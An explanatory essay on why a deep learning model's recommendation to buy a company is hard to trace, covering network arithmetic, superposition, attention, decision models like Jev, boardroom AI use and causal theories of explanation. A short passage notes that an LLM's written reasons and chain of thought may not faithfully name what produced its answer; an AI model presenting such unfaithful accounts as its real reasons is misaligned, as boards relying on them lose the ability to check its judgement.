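# Why it is hard to trace the reasons behind a deep learning model's recommendation of a corporate action

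## What kinds of models advise companies, and what is opaque about them?

A corporate action is a decision that people make for a company as a whole, such as buying another firm, selling a division, paying a dividend or closing a plant. (Securities markets use the term more narrowly, for events such as dividends and share splits.) Companies now consult deep learning models on such decisions. These are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They are opaque, meaning that usually nobody, including the engineers who built them, can say why they made a particular recommendation, even with access to the inputs, the outputs and every number inside the model.

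In an invented example, a manufacturer of industrial pumps is considering buying a smaller firm that makes pressure sensors. The seller opens a data room, an online store of confidential documents that bidders inspect before committing. It holds five years of accounts, about 400 contracts, the leases, the patents and the papers from one lawsuit. The sensor firm's sales have grown by 14% a year. One customer accounts for 38% of those sales, and a clause deep in its contract lets it leave if the firm changes hands. Each of these facts is a factor, meaning something in the input that may influence the recommendation. The manufacturer runs the documents through a model, which returns "buy". The board wants to know which facts led to that advice, and whether the model missed any that mattered, such as the clause.

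### How a network gets from documents to "buy"

A neural network is a long calculation that runs through layers. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes the usual arrangement: an input layer, an output layer, and one or more "hidden" layers in between. With more than one hidden layer the network counts as deep, which is where deep learning gets its name. Each layer consists of units, and a single unit does very little. It takes the numbers that come from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on, often after replacing any negative total with zero:

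h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose one unit receives the sensor firm's growth rate, 0.14, and the share of its largest customer, 0.38. With weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of 0.2, the unit outputs 0.42 − 0.38 + 0.2 = 0.24. That 0.24 is one of perhaps thousands of inputs to the next layer.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and together they determine its output for every input. The unit above has three parameters, while the open models that Yang, Li and colleagues tested in *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) have between 0.8 billion and 35 billion.

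Engineers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but a training program sets the parameter values. It starts from arbitrary values, runs an example through the network and compares the output with the one the engineers wanted. A standard calculation then shows, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. The program shifts every parameter a little in the better direction and goes on to the next example, until the network stops improving or the money runs out.

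A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained on text. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a page of advice takes several hundred runs. After this initial training, developers train the network further on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check, until it normally produces useful answers to questions.

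### Three kinds of advising model

The oldest design scores a table of figures. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote, followed by models that were each trained for one predefined task. For the sensor firm, an analyst would enter its growth, margin, debt, largest customer's share of sales, and years left on its patents, and a network trained on past acquisitions would return a single score, such as a 71% chance that the purchase pays off. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture fund, had a tool for a similar job as early as 2014, called Vital, which assessed biotech investments on more than 50 risk criteria (Bana and Julka, *The rise of AI board members*, 2026). Somebody has to choose the columns for a scoring network in advance. If no column records what happens to contracts when the firm changes hands,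 the clause cannot influence the score, and the board can learn that without looking inside the network.

An LLM doesn't need data arranged in columns. It can read contracts and accounts as they stand and write a memo that recommends a purchase, suggests an approximate price and gives reasons. Many LLMs also write out reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. The reasons in the memo itself, or in the reply to a director who asks "why?", are called a self-explanation. The same token-by-token calculation produces both of these texts and the word "buy", and neither text is automatically a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what actually produced the recommendation. The board might still think the memo answers its first question, because it looks like a human adviser's work.

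Single-pass decision models, which arrived in September 2026, produce no text. The first was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. The caller supplies a state *s* (the facts of the situation), a question *q* and a list of options *O*. As Yang and colleagues define the type, the model returns a probability *p(o | s, q, O)* for each option *o*, and its answer is the option with the highest probability. The model computes these probabilities in one pass through its layers, which takes Jev about 0.2 seconds. For the sensor firm, the whole output might be "buy: 0.83; do not buy: 0.17".

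Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, sums up the design as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The training aims for calibration, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% should turn out right, according to the company profile in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). TypeSafe leaves out explanations because it wants many quick decisions without using computation on a detailed account of each, as Kumari explains in *What is Jev?* (2026).

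A decision model can be nearly identical internally to an LLM. Duan and colleagues made two decision models out of ordinary open LLMs. They restricted the first token of the answer to the labels of the valid options, read the probabilities of those labels, and trained each model to bring this immediate answer closer to the one it would have reached after writing out its reasoning. Users of the finished models never see any written reasoning.

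No company appears to have made an acquisition based on Jev's recommendation. The published uses are smaller, such as deciding whether a customer's message is a request for a refund, the example in Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. A request to Jev can hold only some tens of thousands of tokens, so someone would first have to cut down the documents in the data room. Yang and colleagues also found that Jev cannot make decisions that an LLM makes only by writing out intermediate steps. This type of model still matters to boards because its makers intend it to work inside larger systems, where it picks among options and an LLM does the writing. A board that received a memo from such a system could be reading reasons that the LLM wrote for a choice that a different model made.

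### What boards use now

Directors reportedly use AI to compare their company with its peers, prepare meetings, test strategy against scenarios, and help with decisions on investment, pricing and staff. This list comes from a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, Bell's *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, for example, announced in early 2024 that an AI system named Aiden Insight would join its board as a non-voting observer, with tasks including risk assessment and support for strategic planning.

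In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest firms on the London exchange, to acknowledge that an AI agent supports its board. Its directors and executives use the tool to plan agendas and analyse matters before important meetings, Birchall reports in *Bots in the boardroom* (2026). That month Diligent (2026), which sells software to boards, announced a product called "AI Board Member". Despite its name, the product is an assistant that retrieves board papers, industry news and public research, gives assessments on request and takes minutes. The example closest to the invented case is a company that often makes acquisitions, where, according to Diligent's chief executive, one director asks the AI to argue against every deal.

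Estimates of how common AI use is depend on whether a survey asks about individual directors or their boards. In a survey by OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, most of them through public consumer models. When the accountancy firm PwC asked 638 US directors about their boards in 2025, 35% said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work, according to Bell. OnBoard has a commercial interest in a high figure, and the surveys are a year apart, but both results can be true because a director may consult a chatbot that the board never adopted. The company may then have no record of what the director asked or which documents they supplied, so anyone trying to explain the advice later would lack its inputs.

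### Advice to a board and decisions by a machine

These tools advise, but a few organisations have given a system a vote. Deep Knowledge Ventures is said to have given one to Vital. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI board member called SKAI in 2025. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful, but the fund has kept SKAI in place as a pilot, according to Birchall.

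Such cases are rare because most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons. Bana and Julka draw the legal boundary between decision support, which a model may provide, and decision-making authority, which stays with people. In the sensor-firm case, the model provides decision support. It returns "buy", and then the human directors, who have a duty to inform themselves, vote. They must decide how much weight to give the advice, which is hard without knowing what it is based on.

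In practice, a model meant only to aid a decision can end up making it, without anyone deciding that it should. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for closer review. Jev's scores are formally only an aid, but they rule out the other 4,000 candidates. Similarly, if a model cut a list of 300 possible acquisitions to ten, the board would never see the other 290 firms and would have no recommendation about them to question. Birchall cites a survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives in which 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, also builds AI software for boards.

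### Three sources of opacity

A model may be opaque for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. In *How the machine thinks*, an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar classification systems, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy by companies or states, the public's technical illiteracy, and both the way machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. Later writers build on this distinction.

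Models that advise companies are often opaque because their developers keep details secret. TypeSafe publishes neither Jev's parameters nor its training data, and customers can use the model only through the company's servers. A contract or a regulator could require TypeSafe to share this information. A model can also be opaque to board members who lack the knowledge to follow a technical description of it, but the board can hire someone who has that knowledge.

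Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from the model itself. Developers released open imitations of Jev within weeks of its launch, and Duan and colleagues have published a decision model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its parameters are public, and the experts who trained it can recompute any output exactly. But a director who asks why the model recommended "buy" can't learn that from a list of multiplications. This is the kind of opacity that makes it hard to trace a recommendation, which means establishing which factors produced it and how.

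Müller adds that opacity is a relation between a system and a particular person. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution running the system could find out the reasons but does not pass them on. In the standard "black box" case, the experts do not know the reasons either. Müller reserves "deep opacity" for systems whose workings no expert could uncover even with the best efforts. Whether the models that advise companies are opaque in the standard way or the deep way depends on how much tracing methods can uncover.

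People are not very good at explaining their own decisions, and Müller cites the objection that critics hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Müller replies that nobody needs full transparency. Users need to be able to justify the decisions they base on a system, and higher stakes require more justification. By that measure, buying a company requires much more justification than choosing a restaurant tip.

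Suppose the pump manufacturer's supplier hands over every parameter, and the board hires an engineer who knows the model's design thoroughly. The engineer can run the data room through the model again and get "buy" again, but cannot find where in the parameters 14% growth outweighed dependence on one customer, or tell from them whether the clause in that customer's contract made any difference.

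## Why does a deep network contain no decision rule that a person can read?

Some models contain a rule that a person can read. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The factors have ordinary names, such as debt ratio and number of late payments. According to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), FICO named interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

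A scorecard for the sensor firm might start every target at 50 points, add 20 if sales growth is above 10%, subtract 25 if one customer accounts for more than 30% of sales, and add 10 if the main patents have over five years left. The firm meets all three conditions and gets 55 points, and the scorecard recommends buying any target that scores above 50. A director can see that dependence on one customer lowered the firm's score by 25 points and would lower any other firm's by the same amount. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), the size and sign of a weight in such a model directly indicate what the factor contributes.

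A person can also read a decision tree, which is a series of questions such as "Does one customer account for more than 30% of sales?" and "Can that customer leave if the firm changes hands?" Each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation.

### What training optimises

Nobody writes a readable decision rule for a deep network, and training does not favor one, because the error that training reduces does not depend on whether a person can read the result. In the first and longest stage of an LLM's training, that error measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. Nobody specifies at that stage what a good acquisition is. How the model handles growth rates and contracts starts as a by-product of fitting text, and later training adjusts it.

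Whether the training program should raise or lower a parameter also depends on the current values of the others. If a unit feeds into the final score with a weight of −2, the program raises the score by lowering the weights on the unit's positive inputs. If that weight were +2, the program would raise them instead. No parameter has a function of its own, so its value means little without the others.

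### A network small enough to read

Two inputs are enough to produce behaviour that no scorecard can copy. Let x₁ be 1 if the target sells in the buyer's market and 0 if it doesn't. Let x₂ be 1 if the target sells a product like the buyer's. The network has two hidden units and a score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − 2h₂

| Target | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
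| Different market, different product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same market, different product | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different market, similar product | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same market, similar product | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The scores make some business sense. The buyer could sell a new product to its existing customers, or take a product it understands into a new market. A firm with neither link has little to do with the buyer, while a firm with both is a direct competitor, and buying it might cause trouble with the competition authority.

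Selling in the buyer's market raises the score from 0 to 1 if the product is different, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the product is similar. The parameters don't show this directly, since the weight on x₁ is +1 in both hidden units. When only h₁ is above zero, the network reduces to x₁ + x₂, so x₁ counts for +1. When both units are above zero, it reduces to 2 − x₁ − x₂, so x₁ counts for −1. In effect, the network contains two scorecards, and the input determines which one applies.

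A single scorecard would have to give one point for the market and one for the product, so a direct competitor would get two points instead of none. Replacing the fixed points with a curve for each factor would not help, because the model would still add up separate contributions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that such additive models stay readable because they leave out interactions, cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. Deep networks include interactions, which is one reason they can be more accurate.

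A different set of parameters gives the same four scores:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = g₁ + g₂

Now the weights on x₁ are +1 and −1. Training could produce either network, depending on its arbitrary starting values. Lipton points out that training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee, so the numbers inside them depend partly on where training happened to start.

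A person can still read both networks by trying all four inputs and noticing that the score is 1 when exactly one of the two statements is true. With 50 yes-or-no factors, there would be about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and testing one per second would take some 36 million years. The number of small scorecards can grow just as fast. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of units above zero and units at zero. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although real inputs produce only a small fraction of these patterns. Many LLMs use smoother functions than max(0, …), so a factor's effective weight changes gradually instead of jumping.

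### From nine parameters to trillions

The two-input network has nine parameters, counting the constants. Large deep networks now have far more than the "millions of parameters" often attributed to them. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight LLM (anyone can download its parameters) from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers. Reading them at one per second would take about 89,000 years. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts DeepSeek's largest open model at 1.6 trillion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares five smaller open models with between 375 billion and 975 billion.

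Models of this size could plausibly advise a company on its finances. In *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has as many parameters as K3, scored 83% on Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. This was the best result for an open-weight model. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 96%.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. A small part of the network selects which groups of parameters to use for each token. A word in a contract can therefore affect which parameters process it, as well as the numbers that pass through them.

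### Concepts without a unit of their own

A network of this size would be easier to read if each unit stood for one thing, such as "this contract can end early". Researchers have found some units like that, mostly in networks that process images. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that they seem to be rare in LLMs. A concept is usually spread over many units, which is called a distributed representation, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

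Geometry explains how this can work. The numbers that a layer passes on, say *n* of them, are the coordinates of a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Many researchers model a concept as a direction in that space. If the concept is present, the network moves the point some distance in its direction, and if several concepts are present, the movements add up:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here each *w* is the direction of one concept and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. If all the directions had to be at right angles to each other, a layer with *n* dimensions could hold only *n* concepts. In superposition, the layer holds more than *n* concepts, so their directions overlap somewhat.

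The smallest instructive case, from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, fits three concepts into two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. Let the concepts be a change-of-control clause, a pending lawsuit and an expiring patent, with these directions:

- clause: (1, 0)
- lawsuit: (−0.5, 0.87)
- patent: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the lawsuit is present, the layer passes on −0.5 and 0.87. The next layer checks for each concept by multiplying these two numbers by that concept's own coordinates and adding the results. The total is 1 for the lawsuit and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Replacing negative totals with zero correctly leaves 1 for the lawsuit and 0 for the others, even though the first number helps represent all three concepts and neither number represents the lawsuit alone.

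The scheme works less well when concepts occur together. When the clause and the lawsuit are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three concepts are present, the movements cancel out and the layer passes on (0, 0), the same output as when none are present, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

Two directions picked at random in three dimensions often overlap a good deal, but in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle. K3's layers pass on 7,168 numbers per token, according to Moonshot AI. Even the closest two of a million random directions in a space with that many dimensions would be about 85 degrees apart. The number of directions that fit with only a small overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a network can store and read back exponentially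 many concepts if only a few are active at a time. Language meets this condition fairly well, because any one passage deals with only a few of the things that people write about.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can lead to superposition. They gave small networks five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually all present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

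A network can use the same units to compute several functions, as well as to store several concepts, but whether it learns to do so depends on how training measures error. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 units was trained to compute 100 functions. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and dropped the others. When the experimenters penalised large errors more heavily, the network used five to seven units for each function, and each unit served 10 to 12 functions.

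It is uncertain how much of this applies to a commercial LLM, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about extending their results to real networks. Shi and colleagues add that a unit with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. If two concepts each have their own unit and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both concepts, even though the directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a trained model. The difference matters to researchers who try to extract concepts from a network, but in either case a person who looks at one unit finds a mixture of concepts.

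Some of the overlap is also useful to the network. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) revives an argument made by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in the 1980s that related concepts should share part of their representation, so that what a network learns about one carries over to the other. If "depends on one customer" and "depends on one supplier" point in similar directions, a model that has learned to treat the first as a risk will tend to treat the second as one too. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of meaningful overlap in LLMs, for a fairly small set of concepts that people had rated. So the overlap that makes units hard to read probably also helps the model deal with companies unlike any in its training data.

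### Attention mixes the words

An LLM doesn't receive the factors in separate columns. The words "may terminate" in the customer's contract matter only in combination with the words that state who may terminate and when. The network combines them through attention.

In its standard form, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every token *j* up to that point by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives a match score *s*ᵢⱼ (after some rescaling). The layer turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses those shares to mix the values:

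aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

With match scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. After one such layer, the numbers stored for "terminate" can include information from "change of control" earlier in the sentence. The next layer then combines these already mixed numbers. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, which also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the last layer, the numbers at any position may depend on anything earlier in the text.

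The layer computes the shares anew for every text, so they are not parameters. Someone who has the full list of parameters knows only how the layer computes the shares, and can't tell how strongly the clause will affect the numbers behind "buy" without running the model on the actual documents.

### Open parameters and unreadable trees

Access to a model's weights does not provide a readable decision rule. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that K3's parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and anyone with enough disk space can open the files. This is an advantage over a secret model, because researchers can change values inside the network, run it again and see what happens. But both versions of the two-input network are also completely open, and neither list of weights includes the statement "exactly one of the two". Finding that rule required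 running the network on every possible input, which nobody can do for K3.

Given this objection, it would be too strong to say that the network has no rule. The parameters fully determine the probability of "buy" for every input, so in that limited sense they are the rule. Some of the model's decisions may even follow a short pattern that nobody has found yet, but a person cannot read that pattern off the parameters.

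Lipton's objection is harder to answer. He argues that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not readable by nature either. A person can't hold in mind a linear model with thousands of factors, and a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact network. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. And to match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs factors that engineers have heavily processed. A director can interpret a weight on "debt", but perhaps not one on the logarithm of a ratio adjusted for sector, season and firm size.

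Size alone can make any model unreadable as a whole, as Lipton argues, but the board wants to understand one recommendation, and some models make that easier than others. A decision tree that covers every combination of 20 yes-or-no factors has more than a million endpoints, but a director could read the 20 questions leading to any one of them in a minute. A linear model with 10,000 factors gives 10,000 contributions to the score, and an analyst can sort them by size and read the largest. K3 uses 104 billion parameters to compute a single token, and the result has no comparable breakdown.

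Interactions also occur in other kinds of model. A collection of several hundred decision trees whose results are added together has many of them, and people find it hard to follow. But every question in every tree refers to a factor that somebody named, whereas in a deep network only the inputs and the final output have names. The layers in between work with quantities that emerged in training. Nobody has identified most of these quantities, and a single number may contribute to many of them at once. If a network has two yes-or-no inputs, a person can do without the names by trying every case, but nobody can try every case when the input is five years of accounts and about 400 contracts.

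## What would it mean to trace a recommendation to its factors?

Even when a rule fits on one line, people can disagree about why it gave a particular answer. Suppose that the pump manufacturer's model, unlike any real deep network, followed this rule:

buy if (growth is high OR the price is low) AND there is no lawsuit

The sensor firm is growing quickly and its price is low. The lawsuit in the data room ended in a settlement, so none is pending, and the rule returns "buy". A director who asks why may have any of five questions in mind:

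- Which factors were necessary, meaning that a change to one of them alone would have changed the recommendation?
- Which factors were sufficient, meaning that they would have preserved the recommendation without the other changeable information?
- How much did each factor contribute?
- By what internal process did the model arrive at "buy"?
- Do good reasons support buying the firm?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use a red car to illustrate the problem. The car may be red because someone painted it red, because its owner likes red, and because the dealer had no other colour. All three reasons can be true at once, and which of them explains the colour depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer.

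### Necessary and sufficient factors

The rule would still have recommended "buy" if the sensor firm's growth had been low or its price had been high, as long as only one of these had changed. So neither high growth nor a low price was necessary. The absence of a lawsuit was necessary, because a pending one would have changed the answer. It was not sufficient, since the rule rejects a slow-growing, expensive firm that has no lawsuit. The absence of a lawsuit was sufficient when combined with either high growth or a low price, because the remaining factor then makes no difference.

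A board that asked for "the reasons" could therefore receive several different lists, all of them correct. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) describe a case with the same form, that of a college applicant named Greg. Greg passed the entrance exam, which was necessary, and also had work experience and an earlier application, either of which would have met the remaining condition. Darwiche and Hirth conclude that nobody can complete the sentence "Greg got in because…" with a single set of Greg's characteristics. They instead offer the "complete reason", which joins all the smallest sufficient sets with "or". For the sensor firm, it is "no lawsuit, and either high growth or a low price". The complete reason is unique, but it is a condition rather than a list of facts, and here it just repeats the rule.

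A readable scorecard has the same problem. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) includes a small linear model in which one factor has a weight of 0.4, two others have 0.1 each, and the threshold is 0.5. Multiplying these numbers by 100 gives a scorecard with 40 points for no lawsuit, 10 for high growth, 10 for a low price, and "buy" at 50 or more. This scorecard agrees with the one-line rule in all eight possible cases. The director can read every weight, but still has to decide whether growth counts as a reason when the firm would have passed without those 10 points.

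Changing one factor at a time can also mislead. In the two-input network described earlier, a target that sells a different product in the buyer's market scores 1. Changing either factor alone lowers the score to 0, so both are necessary, but changing both leaves it at 1. Darwiche and Hirth prove that when a decision stays the same despite a change in a necessary factor, as it does here, none of the original sufficient sets supports it any longer.

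### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Nobody knows the rule inside a real model, so analysts have to estimate necessity and sufficiency by experiment. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this at the bank BNY with LLMs that match clients to financial advisors. Let *y* be the model's answer to the original input. For each factor *f*, they ran the model three times with only *f* changed, and three times with *f* kept and the other changeable information removed:

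necessity(f) = share of runs with f changed in which the answer is not y

sufficiency(f) = share of runs with only f kept in which the answer is still y

Each client profile had 18 fields. A field's necessity was measured by replacing its value with a very different valid one. Its sufficiency was measured by keeping its value and marking the other 17 fields as unknown, but the list of advisors was left in place because the model can't choose without it. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) uses similar scores to judge explanations of models that estimate the risk of drilling prospects.

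The scores depend on what replaces the removed information. For the one-line rule, suppose an analyst fills the gaps at random, with high and low equally likely for both growth and price. The last two columns differ only in how common lawsuits are among the replacement cases.

| Factors | Necessity | Sufficiency if 50% of targets face a lawsuit | Sufficiency if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | 0% | 50% | 90% |
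| Low price | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| No lawsuit | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| High growth and low price | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| High growth and no lawsuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low price and no lawsuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule and the firm are the same in both columns, but the absence of a lawsuit is more sufficient than high growth in one and less sufficient in the other. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) therefore make the choice of comparison cases, which they call the context, part of the definition. They also define necessity differently, as the share of all "buy" cases in which the factor is present. If all eight combinations are equally likely, three lead to "buy" and two of those have high growth, so the necessity of high growth is 67%. An analyst using another definition may report 0% and also be right.

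Requiring a set of factors to pass both tests does not help, because the sets in the last two rows of the table both pass in full. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on time series models, defines a joint score for the two tests as the probability that keeping a set preserves the output and removing it changes the output.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) also distinguishes weaker and stronger meanings of "sufficient". In a weaker sense, setting some variables is enough to produce the output when the rest are left alone. In the logical sense, which Darwiche and Hirth use, the output must stay the same whatever values the rest take. Marking 17 fields as unknown is a much easier test to pass, because it tries only one alternative to their original values.

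Analysts also have to decide how large a change to make. Cutting growth from 14% to 12% might not change the recommendation, even if a cut to −10% would reverse it. They also can't always change one factor without changing others, though the definitions in Mothilal and Tan assume they can. If someone edits the growth rate in a summary but leaves five years of accounts unchanged, the model may respond to the contradiction rather than to the lower growth.

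Some effects do not show up in the final answer. If lower growth moved a decision model from "buy: 0.83" to "buy: 0.55", the recommendation would still be to buy, so growth would not be necessary, but it clearly contributed. How much each factor contributed is harder to define when either one would be enough on its own. Under the one-line rule, when growth is high and the price is low, losing either factor alone leaves the answer unchanged, but losing both reverses it. Dividing credit between them requires a convention, such as the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over all combinations of the others.

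### Causes and backup causes

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the basic idea to Hume in 1748 and credits the best-known theory to David Lewis, who published it in 1973. For Lewis, one event causally depends on a second if the first would not have happened without the second, and a chain of such dependences connects a cause to its effect. To judge what would have happened, Lewis compares the actual world with the most similar possible worlds. With a trained model, an engineer can instead change the input and run the model again.

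The theory has trouble with overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, tried to handle them by testing for dependence under altered circumstances. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. Without the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. High growth and low price would both be causes of "buy" on this definition. They also pass the legal scholar Richard Wright's test, under which a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version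 of Wright's test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition.

Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) changes the definition so that the test may hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. We can then no longer test the lightning by supposing there was no match, so the lightning and the match together are the cause and each is only part of it. Likewise, high growth and low price together would be a cause of "buy". The absence of a lawsuit is a cause under every version of the definition. Halpern says there is no convincing way to show that one definition is right, only that it is useful. Two people who know everything about the sensor firm and the rule could therefore still disagree about whether growth caused the recommendation.

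In other cases, people agree about the cause, but dependence alone does not identify it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but nearly everyone says that her throw broke it.

A model can have backup causes of this kind. One program might check growth first and use the price only if growth is low, while another does the reverse. Both follow the one-line rule and give the same answer for every input. But for the sensor firm, growth produces "buy" in the first program and the price is an unused backup, while the second program reverses these roles. Nobody can tell the two programs apart by experimenting with inputs and answers alone. Pawar and colleagues accept this limit and say that their scores do not recover a model's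 internal computations. Halpern and Pearl make causal claims relative to a chosen set of variables, and in this example growth and price look alike unless that set includes the intermediate steps.

### Why buy rather than wait?

A director can narrow the question by saying what else the model might have recommended. Miller (2018) argues in *Contrastive Explanation* that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. If an image classifier labels a bird a crow, the bird's beak and feathers don't explain why the label wasn't "magpie", because magpies have them too. Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability), who argued that such an explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative that didn't happen.

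Suppose the rule rejected a valve maker with high growth, a low price and a pending lawsuit. The lawsuit explains why the model recommended the sensor firm and not the valve maker. If we instead compare the sensor firm with a slow-growing, expensive firm that has no lawsuit, the explanation is growth and price, and either one would have been enough to reject that firm. So a contrast makes the explanation shorter, but doesn't always narrow it to a single factor.

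"Why buy rather than wait?" needs yet another answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 survey, points out that if Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Similarly, high growth may be as good a reason to buy the sensor firm in six months as to buy it now. A rival bidder would be a better reason not to wait. The one-line rule doesn't include waiting as an option, so it can't be used to explain why buying now is better.

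The right explanation also depends on what the director already knows. In the second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, an explanation has to add to the asker's knowledge. A director who knows the rule but hasn't seen the accounts needs to be told about the growth rate, while the finance director, who knows the accounts, needs to be told the rule.

### Good reasons

An analyst can judge whether good reasons justify the purchase without knowing what caused the model to recommend it. The analyst would check the growth rate against the accounts, estimate the firm's value and read the largest customer's contract. The purchase might be sound even if the model had recommended it because of the confident tone of the seller's brochure.

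A fully traced recommendation can also be bad. The one-line rule ignores the customer who may leave, so it would return "buy" even if 38% of sales were about to disappear. Pawar and colleagues likewise leave open whether the recommendations they traced were accurate, fair or appropriate.

A board might decide that justification is all it needs. That is reasonable if its staff can check everything that matters, but then they must repeat much of the work the model was supposed to save. If nobody has read all 400 contracts, the board is partly relying on the model's judgement, and the factors that produced the recommendation are evidence of whether that judgement can be trusted.

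### What "cannot be traced" can mean

Someone who says a recommendation cannot be traced may mean that no method exists for finding the answer, that no unique answer exists, or that the answer is too long for a person to use.

Methods exist for tracing a small deep network's output to its factors. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes a network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in 256-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. Researchers converted it into a logical circuit with exactly the same behaviour. For one image of a 0, they found that three white pixels were enough to make the network output 0, whatever the values of the other 253. This explanation is short and complete, but it gives little reason to trust the network. The main obstacle to using such conversions on larger systems is that they are difficult to carry out.

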